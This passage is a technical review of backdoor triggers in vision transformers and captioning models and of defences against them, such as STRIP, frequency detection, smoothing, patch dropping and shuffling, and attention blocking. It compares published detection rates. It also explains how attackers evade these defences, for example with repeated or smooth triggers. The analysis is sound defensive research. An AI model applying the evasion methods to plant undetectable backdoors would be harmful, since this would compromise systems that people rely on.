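The formula also has a weakness unrelated to transformers. It averages the uncertainty within each prediction but does not compare the predicted classes, so a clean image would score low if the model confidently assigned each blend to a different class.

Subramanya and colleagues tested STRIP on ImageNet with 100 blends per image, using the pasted square and the hidden trigger. The entropies of clean and triggered images were too close together to give a useful threshold, which they attribute to the diversity of ImageNet and the size of the networks. However, the networks they name as examples are ResMLP and ResNet, so the result is only indirect evidence about transformers. The backdoors in those networks were also weak. In ResMLP, the backdoor worked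 on only about a quarter of source images, and STRIP cannot detect a trigger that has no effect on the model's output.

The faint patch-sized trigger in *PASTA* worked on about 99% of images from the ImageNet subset, so a weak backdoor does not explain why the entropy distributions of clean and triggered images largely overlapped. *PASTA* attributes the overlap to the small size of the change and its slight effect on attention. Blending makes a faint trigger even fainter. If the trigger then fails to activate the backdoor, the predictions are as uncertain as they would be for a clean image.

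STRIP did better against some faint triggers. Prodhan and colleagues tested it on their three captioning models, with thresholds meant to give a 5% false alarm rate. It detected 60.0% of the triggered images on BLIP-2 and 50.6% on InstructBLIP. On LLaVA it did worse than guessing, detecting 34.4% of the triggered images but also flagging 53.1% of the clean ones. STRIP can therefore detect the same kind of trigger moderately well in one model and not at all in another. A check that used only the pixels would not vary between models this way.

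Other detectors that alter the image and query the model have also done poorly on transformers, even against conspicuous local triggers. TeCo damages the image in ways such as blurring and measures how consistently the predicted class changes. Scale-Up multiplies the pixel values by several factors and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Huang and colleagues tested both against three attacks that use optimised local triggers. BadViT targets image classifiers, TrojViT hides its backdoor in the classification layer, and BadCLIP targets CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

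| Attack | TeCo: detection rate | TeCo: false alarm rate | Scale-Up: detection rate | Scale-Up: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 78.0% | 61.9% | 88.7% | 30.7% |
| TrojViT | 55.0% | 51.8% | 85.0% | 42.0% |
| BadCLIP | 99.2% | 39.5% | 91.8% | 65.0% |

Against TrojViT, TeCo was hardly better than flagging half of all images at random, and it was slow, taking 1.8 to 4.3 seconds per image. Scale-Up found most of the triggered images but also flagged at least three in ten clean ones. TrojViT's triggers were large and local, so faintness cannot explain these failures.

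### Looking for unusual frequencies

A frequency detector uses only the image. It describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to differences between neighbouring pixels, and looks for an unusual mix. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, used the discrete cosine transform, which also underlies JPEG compression. For one colour channel of an image N pixels wide and high, it computes

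D(k, l) = wₖwₗ Σₓ Σᵧ g(x, y) cos[π(x + ½)k / N] cos[π(y + ½)l / N]

Here g(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y, and wₖ and wₗ are scaling factors. The indices k and l are the numbers of half-waves across and down the image, so large values correspond to fine detail.

With the usual scaling, the transform leaves the L2 norm unchanged, but it can concentrate a change spread over the whole image into a few coefficients. For example, a ripple that follows one of these waves and changes no pixel by more than one brightness level is almost invisible, yet in a 224×224-pixel image it adds 112 to a single coefficient and nothing to the rest. A small square changes few pixels but many coefficients, because its sharp edges contain many frequencies.

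Natural photographs have little fine detail compared with their broad changes in brightness. Earlier studies found that the average strength of a frequency f in such images falls roughly as 1/f², and Zeng and colleagues saw a similar decline in their own images. A trigger with fine detail therefore stands out at high frequencies, even if it is weak compared with the whole image. All the triggers they examined left high-frequency traces. Pasted squares have sharp edges, and blending two unrelated images makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

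The frequency detector was a classifier trained, without knowledge of the trigger, to separate clean images from ones with generic alterations (random blocks, noise, shadows and faint blends). It found 98.5% of real triggers on average, though none had appeared in training. A detector trained on the raw pixels did far worse, although the pixels contain the same information. On CIFAR-10, for example, it found 1.4% of pasted squares and 30.9% of blended triggers, compared with 90.5% and 96.3% for the frequency detector.

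The false alarm rate varied more. Half of the test images were clean, so the rate can be calculated from the reported accuracy. It was about 2% on CIFAR-10, 12% on German traffic signs and 1.5% on photographs of faces. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to the traffic signs without adjusting it, it found nearly all the triggers but also flagged about 63% of the clean images. Further training based on 100 clean traffic signs reduced false alarms to about 17%, but the detection rate for blended triggers fell to 45.7%. A defender therefore needs clean images similar to those the system will receive.

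The detector never queries the model it protects, so it gives the same result for a given image whether that model is a transformer or a convolutional network. The larger images that transformers usually receive may even make detection easier, since Zeng and colleagues found triggers easier to separate in images more than 160 pixels wide. A trigger with a different frequency content could change the result. They built a smooth trigger without the fine detail that the detector relies on, and it worked 97.25% of the time on a small convolutional network. After further training on that trigger, the detector classified 82.5% of images correctly when tested on it and detected 89.4% of other smoothed triggers that were not in its training data.

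Later work on transformers has produced triggers that seem suited to such a test. In *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) spread a faint change over much of the image and achieved success rates of 95–99.9% on ViT-B and two DeiT models. They judged by eye how well the change was hidden, comparing magnified differences between clean and triggered images, which gives little indication of what a frequency detector would find.

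The frequency trigger of Prodhan and colleagues is a more direct challenge. They describe the triggered images as visually indistinguishable from clean ones but statistically distinct, so a suitable detector might find them. Besides STRIP, they tested two detectors that examine the model's internal vectors. One of these, Spectral Signatures, is named for the mathematics of those vectors, not for frequencies in the image. It found only 4–12% of the triggered images at a 5% false alarm rate. A detector that uses internal vectors can miss a pattern that is clear in the image's frequencies, so a defender cannot judge from this result how well a frequency check would work.

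### Smoothing the image

A defender can also remove fine detail from every image without deciding which ones are suspicious. A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels in a small window around it, giving the most weight to the centre. In one row, the weights might be ¼, ½ and ¼. If a trigger alternately adds and subtracts 4 brightness levels from neighbouring pixels, the filter turns each change of 4 into

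½ × 4 − ¼ × 4 − ¼ × 4 = 0

If the trigger adds 4 to all of them, the average is still 4. The filter removes fine patterns and leaves broad ones.

The filter runs before the transformer splits the image into patches, so it mixes pixels across patch boundaries. With a window of 5 by 5 pixels, only the inner 12 by 12 pixels of a 16-pixel patch depend on that patch alone. The remaining pixels, about 44% of the patch, are mixed with content from neighbouring patches, and some of the trigger spreads into those patches. A plain white square would survive this, since its inner 12 by 12 pixels would remain white.

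*PASTA* tested the filter on its own faint patch-sized trigger. Without smoothing, the attack success rate was at least 99.6% in every case. The table gives the rate after smoothing for images with one or more copies of the trigger, placed either in the same patches in every image or in random ones.

| Copies of the trigger | ImageNet subset, 3 × 3 | ImageNet subset, 5 × 5 | CIFAR-10, 3 × 3 | CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 |
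|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed | 62.3% | 1.2% | 91.2% | 27.5% |
| 1, random | 34.4% | 0.8% | 78.3% | 18.2% |
| 10, fixed | 100% | 4.5% | 100% | 82.2% |
| 10, random | 99.2% | 3.3% | 99.8% | 61.3% |
| 20, random | 99.2% | 5.7% | 100% | 67.6% |

The larger filter almost disabled the trigger on the ImageNet subset, even with twenty copies. On CIFAR-10, a single copy still worked on 18–28% of images, and ten copies worked on 61–82%. Both datasets have ten classes, so rates near 1% are possible only if the test left out images already in the target class. The remaining success on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't come from counting those images.

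Smoothing barely changed clean accuracy. With the larger filter, it fell by at most 1.6 percentage points on the ImageNet subset and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. The percentages all match whole numbers of images out of 512, so a fall of 1.6 points is about eight images. Accuracy on the ImageNet subset was only 80–86% before smoothing, compared with 96% in the paper's main experiments, so smoothing might change clean accuracy by a different amount in a more accurate model.

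The trigger survived better on CIFAR-10 even though its norm in the main experiments was about 0.5, a quarter of that on the ImageNet subset. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and have little fine detail once enlarged for the transformer, so the network might detect even a weak remnant of the trigger.

*PASTA* suggests that extra copies of the trigger help because some land in parts of the image that withstand smoothing better. The smoothed trigger also appears to fail on some images almost wherever it is placed. On CIFAR-10, one randomly placed copy worked 18.2% of the time after the stronger smoothing. If each copy had an independent 18.2% chance of working, at least one would work on about 87% of images with ten copies and 98% with twenty. The measured rates were 61.3% and 67.6%.

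Smoothing had equally mixed results on the captioning models. Prodhan and colleagues blurred images containing their spread trigger and, in a separate test, saved them with JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail. For the captioning dataset on which the trigger had worked best, the success rates were:

| Model | No filter | Gaussian blur | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 61.5% | 64.0% |
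| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 75.9% | 64.0% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 8.5% | 53.2% |

Blurring nearly disabled the backdoor in LLaVA but left it working on most images in the other two models. A filter that stops an attack on one model may therefore fail against the same attack on another.

None of these filters was tested against a trigger designed to withstand smoothing. The smooth trigger of Zeng and colleagues shows that a backdoor does not need fine detail, at least in a convolutional network, and Abbasi and colleagues warn that triggers robust to image transformations can evade such checks. A stronger filter would remove broader patterns, but also more of the detail the model needs to recognise clean images.

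Where smoothing does work, it could also help a defender detect triggers. The model would classify each image before and after smoothing, and a change in the predicted class would raise an alarm. This test would miss any trigger that survived the filter, and it would raise false alarms on some clean images. The false alarm rate could be higher than the small loss of accuracy suggests, because predictions that change from wrong to right also raise alarms, but they offset losses in accuracy.

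## Dropping and shuffling patches to expose a trigger

Smoothing removes fine detail, so a large, conspicuous trigger usually survives it, but the drop-and-shuffle test also works on conspicuous triggers. It removes or rearranges whole square patches of the image and counts how often the predicted class changes. Doan and colleagues posted it in 2022 and presented it at the AI conference AAAI in 2023. They describe it as the first defence to use a behaviour specific to vision transformers. It caught most triggered images in their experiments, but other groups have since reported detection rates from 0% to 100%.

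### How a transformer responds to a damaged image

The defender divides the image into a grid of equal cells, which need not match the transformer's own patches. To drop patches, the defender blanks out a few cells at random. To shuffle them, the defender rearranges all the cells in a random order. The transformer then cuts the altered image into patches as usual, so any content that has moved gets the position encoding of its new location.

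Doan and colleagues tested how dropping and shuffling image cells affected a vision transformer and three convolutional networks. When they dropped cells from clean images, the transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs fell only slightly, even with almost half of the image missing. It fell more on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. On images with a pasted square trigger, the attack success rate fell sharply when only a few cells were dropped. The convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern, with clean accuracy falling more and the attack success rate falling less.

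Shuffling had the opposite effect on the transformer. Clean accuracy fell sharply, but a reflection spread over the whole image still activated the backdoor nearly as often as before. Every cell contains part of the reflection, so shuffling moves the parts without removing any. Doan and colleagues suggest that the transformer learns to recognise such a trigger wherever its parts are. Dropping cells was less useful against reflections, and its effect did not differ consistently between the two kinds of network.

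An image with a local trigger should therefore change class more often than usual when cells are dropped, and an image with a spread trigger should change class less often than usual when cells are shuffled.

### The test step by step

Let f(x) be the class that the model predicts for image x. The defender runs T random trials of each operation and counts the changes of class:

F_d(x) = Σₜ 1[f(Dₜ(x)) ≠ f(x)]

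F_s(x) = Σₜ 1[f(Sₜ(x)) ≠ f(x)]

Dₜ drops a random set of cells in trial t, Sₜ shuffles the cells, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two classes differ and 0 if they agree. The test then works as follows:

1. The defender computes both counts for a small set of clean images, fewer than 1,000 in the original experiments.
2. The defender sets the dropping threshold k_d at the 90th percentile of F_d, the value that 90% of the clean images do not exceed, and the shuffling threshold k_s at the 10th percentile of F_s.
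3. For each incoming image, the defender runs the same trials and computes F_d and F_s.
4. The defender flags the image if F_d > k_d or F_s < k_s.

The two conditions cover both types of trigger, so the defender does not need to know which type the attacker chose. The test requires 2T + 1 predictions per image. When Huang and colleagues timed it, it took 0.67 to 0.83 seconds per image, about fifty times as long as their own detector, which runs the model once.

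The percentiles also limit the false alarm rate. At most 10% of the clean images used for calibration lie above k_d and at most 10% lie below k_s, so the test should flag no more than about 20% of similar clean images. The two groups probably share few images, because an image that changes class easily when cells are dropped is unlikely to keep its class when they are shuffled.

The counts are whole numbers, so ties can push the rate lower. If more than 90% of clean images never change class under dropping, k_d is 0 and the dropping condition flags fewer than 10% of clean images. Ties can also disable the shuffling half of the test. If at least 10% of clean images keep their class in every shuffle, k_s is 0, and the shuffling condition never flags anything because no count can fall below zero.

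### The chance of hitting the trigger

In the original experiments, dropping about 10% of an 8 by 8 grid consistently gave good results. That is six cells out of 64. If the trigger fits inside one cell, a single trial removes it with probability

6/64 ≈ 9.4%

and the chance of removing it at least once in ten trials is

1 − (58/64)¹⁰ ≈ 63%

In the other 37% of cases, the trigger survives all ten trials. F_d is then zero and the dropping condition misses the image, unless a blank cell elsewhere changes the prediction.

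Even when a trial does hit the trigger, the count stays low, averaging less than one change in ten trials and less than two in twenty. The result therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which depends on how stable the model's predictions are for clean images. The table shows binomial detection rates for 20 trials with six dropped cells. It assumes that the trigger always works when intact and never works when any part is missing, and that blank cells elsewhere have no effect.

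| Threshold k_d | Trigger in one cell | Trigger in two cells | Trigger in four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 changes | 86% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 changes | 29% | 73% | 98% |
| 6 changes | 0.2% | 5% | 52% |

A small square trigger is much easier to detect when it crosses a corner where four cells meet than when it lies inside one cell, provided that losing a quarter of the trigger disables it.

### Results in the original experiments

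Doan and colleagues tested the method on models whose backdoor trigger was either a pasted square or a reflection. The table shows their results for two transformers and one of the convolutional networks.

| Model | Dataset | Square: detection rate | Square: false alarm rate | Reflection: detection rate | Reflection: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 0.5% | 90.0% | 16.8% |
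| ViT | GTSRB | 94.9% | 1.2% | 84.1% | 4.4% |
| ViT | TinyImageNet | 95.8% | 35.3% | 90.9% | 12.3% |
| DeiT | CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 3.8% | 66.8% | 18.5% |
| DeiT | GTSRB | 93.6% | 2.3% | 83.6% | 6.4% |
| DeiT | TinyImageNet | 95.8% | 35.3% | 85.3% | 15.0% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 10.7% | 48.9% | 10.7% |
| ResNet18 | GTSRB | 93.8% | 10.0% | 80.2% | 3.4% |
| ResNet18 | TinyImageNet | 99.0% | 43.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

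The test detected 90% to 96% of pasted squares and 84% to 91% of reflections on ViT. On ResNet18, it detected pasted squares about as well but had a higher false alarm rate on every dataset, and it missed most reflections on TinyImageNet. Huang and colleagues also note in their BackdoorIDS paper that the test does poorly on convolutional encoders.

The text of the original paper gives the false alarm rate for pasted squares on the transformers as "less than 3%". That holds for ViT on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but on TinyImageNet about 35% of clean images were flagged for both transformers, which is too many for a usable product.

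The percentile rule cannot produce such a rate if the calibration images resemble the test images, because its limit is about 20%. A dropping threshold (k_d) of zero could, because a single change of class would then flag an image. Clean images would rarely change class on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but would do so more often on TinyImageNet, where the transformer tolerates missing cells less well.

The false alarm rates also differ between the two triggers, although the clean images are the same. On CIFAR-10, the rate for ViT is 0.5% in one experiment and 16.8% in the other. Some difference is natural because the two models learned different triggers, but one this large suggests that the settings also differed. If each experiment used only the half of the test suited to its trigger, the results overstate how well a defender could do without knowing the trigger type.

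### Cleaning a poisoned training set

In another experiment, which used a local trigger, Doan and colleagues considered a defender who trains the model, suspects the data is poisoned and has no clean images for setting thresholds. They trained each model for 50 passes through the poisoned data, long enough for it to learn the backdoor. They then used this model to find suspicious training images, deleted them and trained again on the rest.

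| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 98.9% | 10.0% |
| ViT | GTSRB | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.5% |
| ViT | TinyImageNet | 86.5% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 92.3% | 15.8% |
| ResNet18 | GTSRB | 98.9% | 96.6% | 0.5% |
| ResNet18 | TinyImageNet | 68.7% | 64.8% | 0.6% |

The 10.0% on CIFAR-10 matches the rate for a model without a backdoor and with ten classes, so ViT no longer had the backdoor on any of the three datasets. The convolutional networks lost more clean accuracy, which Doan and colleagues attribute to clean images the test deleted by mistake.

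Filtering can prevent a backdoor without catching every poisoned image. If 10% of the data contained the trigger and the test found 90% of those images, about 1% of the original data would still be poisoned. That can be too little for a backdoor to work, as it was for Yuan and colleagues' white-square trigger.

However, the thresholds Doan and colleagues used in this experiment, k_d = 0 and k_s = T, are puzzling. Read literally, the second condition deletes any image that keeps its class in even one shuffle. On CIFAR-10, a model guessing at random among ten classes would pick the original class at least once in ten trials for 65% of images, so the condition would remove most of the training data. Yet ViT's accuracy did not fall. The experiment may have relied on dropping alone, or the pretrained model may have needed only a small part of the data.

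### Later tests disagree

At least three groups have since measured how many triggered images the test detects on transformers. *PASTA* tested it on ViT-Base with four datasets. In *DF-LoGiT*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the patch-dropping half of the test to try it on their own attack, in which the backdoor responds when an image contains at least two of three small squares. Huang and colleagues compared the test with their own detector.

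| Test | Model and data | Trigger | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PASTA* | ViT-Base, four datasets | Pasted square | 0–3.4% | 9.2–10.4% |
| *PASTA* | ViT-Base, four datasets | BadViT | 0–35.4% | 8.8–11.0% |
| *PASTA* | ViT-Base, four datasets | TrojViT | 0–49.4% | 8.0–16.2% |
| *PASTA* | ViT-Base, four datasets | Warp | 0.2–4.4% | 7.4–10.8% |
| Shen and colleagues | DeiT-small, ImageNet | Two of the three squares | 6.2% | 9.0% |
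| Shen and colleagues | DeiT-small, ImageNet | All three squares | 0% | 9.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | DeiT-tiny, Caltech-101 | BadViT | 90.6% | 18.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | DeiT-small, TinyImageNet | TrojViT | 87.6% | 21.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | CLIP, ImageNet | BadCLIP | 87.0% | 26.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | CLIP, ImageNet | Optimised blend | 88.2% | 20.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | ViT-small, TinyImageNet | Smooth spread trigger | 100% | 17.1% |
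| Huang and colleagues | ViT-small, TinyImageNet | Clean-label attack | 0% | 20.2% |

*PASTA* contradicts the original result for pasted squares. Averaged over all the attacks in the paper, the test detected 10.34% of triggered images and flagged 9.79% of clean ones, which is about as good as flagging one image in ten at random. *PASTA*, like Doan and colleagues, uses "FNR" (false negative rate) for the share of clean images flagged, but this is a false alarm rate.

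Huang and colleagues reported detection rates much closer to the original ones, but with far more false alarms than ViT had on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They also found two attacks on pretrained encoders somewhat harder to detect, with detection rates of 85.4% and 76.0%. Both sets of results include BadViT and TrojViT, with very different detection rates, so the choice of attack alone cannot explain the disagreement.

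Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*, also tested the defence on several backdoored transformers across six datasets, measuring how often each attack still worked. The success rate fell from 95–99% to 34–59% for TrojViT and from 91–98% to 51–61% for DBIA, which uses a large optimised square as its trigger. The paper's own attack still worked on 72–91% of images. The defence weakened most local triggers but did not reliably stop them.

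The hidden trigger attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it on four of the six datasets. On CIFAR-100, for example, its success rate rose from 78.8% to 90.1%. The rates with and without the defence may come from separately trained models, in which case small differences between attacks mean little.

### What could explain the conflict

Shen and colleagues followed the original settings closely, with an 8 by 8 grid, six dropped cells and 20 trials. Their threshold, set at the 90th percentile of clean ImageNet images, was six changes in the model's prediction. Many ImageNet classes are similar, so a model can switch between them when a small part of the image is missing. At that threshold, the binomial calculation predicts a detection rate of about 5% for two squares that the backdoor needs together, and the measured rate was 6.15%. For a single square inside one cell, the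 predicted rate is only 0.2%.

A threshold set on unstable clean images is therefore enough to make the patch-dropping half of the defence fail, whatever the attack. Reproducing the original results would require much more favourable conditions. With k_d at 0 and a trigger inside one cell, detecting 90% to 96% of images would take 24 to 33 trials, or fewer if the trigger covered several cells.

The steep early fall in attack success that Doan and colleagues saw suggests that either their square trigger covered parts of several cells or blank cells elsewhere in the image also disturbed the backdoor. If the square had fitted inside one cell and nothing else mattered, dropping 10% of the cells would have lowered the success rate by only about 10%.

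Unstable images cannot be the whole explanation for *PASTA*, which also found a detection rate of only 3.4% for pasted squares on CIFAR-10. Its test apparently removed far more of each image. *PASTA* repeated each operation 100 times on randomly selected patches. If that means 100 random picks from the 196 patches of an image, with repeats allowed, any one patch escapes with probability

(195/196)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 60%

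On the ImageNet subset, pasted-square triggers still worked on 58.2% of images after patch dropping, and BadViT's triggers worked on 54.2%. At a dropping rate of 10%, about 90% of the triggers should have survived.

Removing more patches makes each trial more likely to remove the trigger, but it also makes clean predictions less stable, which raises the detection threshold. With 40% of the patches missing, an image with a one-patch trigger changes class in about 40% of trials. If the least stable tenth of clean images change class in more than half of the trials, the threshold is above 50% and triggered images rarely reach it. Running more trials makes them even less likely to reach it, because the proportion of trials in which they change class then stays closer to 40%.

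*PASTA*'s own faint trigger fits this account. On the ImageNet subset, dropping patches disrupted it more than it disrupted the pasted square, leaving it active on only 38.2% of images, and the detection rate was higher, at 31.4% compared with 0.6% for the pasted square. BadViT fits less well. Its trigger stayed active after dropping about as often as the pasted square did, yet the test detected 35.4% of its images.

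The shuffling half may explain more of the difference. If both halves work and few clean images fail both, the false alarm rate should be close to 20%. Huang and colleagues' eight measurements average 21%, but *PASTA*'s average is about 10%, as expected if only one half worked. This could happen if many clean images kept the same predicted label through every shuffle, which would set k_s to 0. *PASTA*'s shuffling seems to have been mild, since the models still classified 61–73% of clean images correctly afterwards. If each repeat swapped one random pair of patches, about 36% of the patches would never have moved.

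If the shuffling half of the defence was active, that could also explain how Huang and colleagues detected BadViT, even though its trigger is local. The trigger works almost anywhere in the patch grid, so it should survive shuffling as a spread trigger does. Whether it survives depends on the size of the shuffled cells. On an 8 by 8 grid, the cells are 28 pixels wide, and a 16-pixel square from the top left corner lines up with the transformer's patches again in only four of the 64 cells. It always lines up if the cells are the size of a patch. Doan and colleagues found shuffling most consistently effective when the cells were about as large as the patches, although they tested this with reflections as the trigger.

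Some triggers may also meet neither condition. A backdoor that is moderately tolerant of missing cells and moderately sensitive to shuffled ones produces ordinary counts for both. This may explain the result for the clean-label attack, where Huang and colleagues' version of the test flagged 20.2% of clean images but none of the triggered ones.

None of the later tests exactly replicated the original, since none used the same trigger, fine-tuned model and settings. The evidence is still strong enough to reject 90% as a general detection rate for pasted squares. A defender would have to measure the rate for each model, with thresholds set on images like those the model will receive.

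### Repeating the trigger

An adaptive attacker can defeat dropping by placing several copies of the trigger in the image. If ten copies occupy ten different cells and the defender drops six cells, at least four copies remain. Dropping half of an 8 by 8 grid would remove all ten in only about one trial in 2,350, and would reduce clean accuracy on the harder datasets. Gong and colleagues also suggest that the need to preserve clean accuracy limits how many patches the defence can drop or shuffle.

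*PASTA* measured how dropping and shuffling patches affected its own faint trigger on the ImageNet subset. It placed copies of the trigger in fixed or random patches, as in its smoothing experiment. The table gives the attack success rate after each operation.

| Copies of the trigger | Dropping | Shuffling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed | 38.2% | 43.0% | 34.0% |
| 1, random | 37.4% | 43.0% | 33.6% |
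| 10, fixed | 92.6% | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| 20, random | 96.0% | 96.6% | 93.0% |

The test detected 31.4% of images with one fixed copy of the trigger on the ImageNet subset and 73.4% on CIFAR-10. With ten copies, the rates fell to 1.8% and 4.0%. The method relies on a backdoor that works at positions where the model never saw the trigger in training. Ordinary pasted squares seldom produce such a backdoor.

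Repeating the trigger makes it only slightly more visible. Ten copies in separate patches multiply its L2 norm by √10, or about 3.2. For *PASTA*'s trigger on the ImageNet subset, that raises the norm to about 6.6, less than a sixth of the norm of a single pasted square.

The attack of Shen and colleagues gains its protection from a single spare copy. If each square survives dropping with probability p, an image with exactly two squares activates the backdoor with probability p², because it needs both. An image with all three can lose any one of them, so its probability is

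3p²(1 − p) + p³

The measured success rates follow these formulas closely:

| Share of cells dropped | Clean accuracy | Two squares: predicted | Two squares: measured | Three squares: predicted | Three squares: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.0% | 81% | 81.1% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 74.9% | 49% | 49.1% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| 50% | 69.6% | 25% | 24.6% | 50% | 50.1% |

In this model, dropping cells weakened the backdoor almost entirely by removing squares. Blank cells elsewhere had little effect.

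In principle, the shuffling half of the test should catch repeated triggers, because many copies across the image behave much like a spread trigger. *PASTA*'s ten copies kept working on 92.2% of shuffled images. However, the same model still classified 71.6% of clean images correctly after shuffling, so an unchanged prediction was not unusual enough to flag an image as triggered. A more thorough shuffle would change more of the clean predictions and might separate clean images from triggered ones, provided that the copies still worked wherever they landed. Shen and colleagues did not test shuffling, and it might stop their three-square trigger from working, because each square has a fixed place in the image.

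## Finding the trigger on the attention map and covering it

The drop-and-shuffle test removes patches at random, so it often misses a small trigger. Subramanya and colleagues proposed attention blocking alongside their comparison of architectures. This method uses the model's attention to find the region that most influences the predicted class, covers that region with a black square and classifies the image again. It works only if the trigger occupies one small area that stands out on the attention map.

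### Combining the layers into one map

The attention weights of a single layer are a poor guide to which parts of an image matter. By the last layer, each token includes content from many others, so a large weight on one patch's token may reflect content from a different patch. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduces attention rollout, which traces the weights back through all the layers to the original patches.

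Because each layer adds to a token's content instead of replacing it, rollout averages the layer's attention table with the identity matrix I, which stands for each token keeping what it has. It then multiplies the tables together:

Âₖ = ½Aₖ + ½I

R = Â_L … Â₂Â₁

Here Aₖ is the attention table of layer k, averaged over its heads, and L is the number of layers. The [CLS] row of R estimates how much each patch contributes to the final [CLS] token.

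Suppose a network has two layers and three tokens: [CLS], patch 1 and patch 2. Patch 1 shows a mountain bike, and patch 2 contains a trigger. The table gives the attention weights that matter for the [CLS] row, with the averaged weights in brackets.

| Layer and receiving token | From [CLS] | From patch 1 | From patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 0.4 (0.70) | 0.2 (0.10) | 0.4 (0.20) |
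| Layer 1, patch 1 | 0.1 (0.05) | 0.1 (0.55) | 0.8 (0.40) |
| Layer 1, patch 2 | 0.1 (0.05) | 0.1 (0.05) | 0.8 (0.90) |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.2 (0.60) | 0.6 (0.30) | 0.2 (0.10) |

In layer 2, the [CLS] token gives patch 1 three times as much weight as patch 2. But patch 1's token had already taken in a lot of content from patch 2. Rollout adds up every route from each patch to the final [CLS] token:

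patch 1: 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.23

patch 2: 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.33

The remaining 0.44 belongs to the [CLS] token itself. The trigger's patch now has the larger share.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect on the prediction. Across 2,000 sentences, the last layer's raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they compared both methods with a gradient-based measure of importance, and both correlated poorly with it (0.09 and 0.13). They warn that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

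For a defender, plain rollout has another drawback. It gives the same map whichever class the defender asks about, because it uses only the attention weights. A map of the toy image cannot separate the evidence for "mountain bike" from the evidence for "iPod", the attacker's target. Gradient rollout fixes this by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the score for a chosen class would rise if that weight increased. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) describes the calculation, which replaces each averaged table with

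Mₖ = I + mean over heads of (Aₖ ∘ Gₖ)

where Gₖ contains the gradients and ∘ means multiplying matching entries. The tables are then multiplied as before.

Suppose that, in layer 2, the iPod score rises by 2 for each unit of weight on patch 2 and does not depend on the weight on patch 1. The mountain bike score rises by 1 for each unit of weight on patch 1 and does not depend on the weight on patch 2. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the gradients in layer 1 are zero. The map for "iPod" then gives patch 2 a value of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and patch 1 a value of 0. The map for "mountain bike" gives patch 1 a value of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and patch 2 a value of 0.

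### Covering the strongest region

Attention blocking uses gradient rollout in five steps:

1. The model classifies the image.
2. The defender computes the gradient rollout map for the predicted class.
3. The defender adds up the map's values within a sliding window and finds the position with the highest total.
4. The defender covers that window with a black square.
5. The model classifies the covered image, and the defender uses this second prediction.

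Summing the values in a window makes the choice less sensitive to a single stray peak. In the main experiments, the window was 30 pixels wide, the same as the trigger, and covered 1.8% of a 224-pixel image.

The method treats every image the same way, so it needs no threshold and no clean images for calibration. It replaces the prediction without raising an alarm. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, an earlier version of the paper, say it takes twice the usual computing time because the model runs twice. That estimate leaves out the backward pass needed to compute the gradients. The defender also needs access to the model's weights, and the model must have suitable attention layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), for example, applies rollout to ViT but not to Swin, whose attention stays within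 small windows.

### Results on hidden triggers

Subramanya and colleagues tested the defence on the hidden trigger attack. They expected this trigger to be harder to locate because it never appears in the training data. For the convolutional networks they used Grad-CAM, which builds a similar map from gradients in a late convolutional layer. The last column of the table comes from the 2022 version. It gives the area shared by the black square and the trigger divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match is 1.

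| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% | 0.47 |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% | 0.66 |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% | 0.27 |
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% | 0.19 |
| ResNet18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 0.04 |

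Blocking removed between 62% and 73% of the successful attacks on the three models with attention. It made little difference to attacks on the convolutional networks and lowered their clean accuracy by 10 to 13 points. ViT-Base was easier to attack than ResNet50 without the defence but much harder with it.

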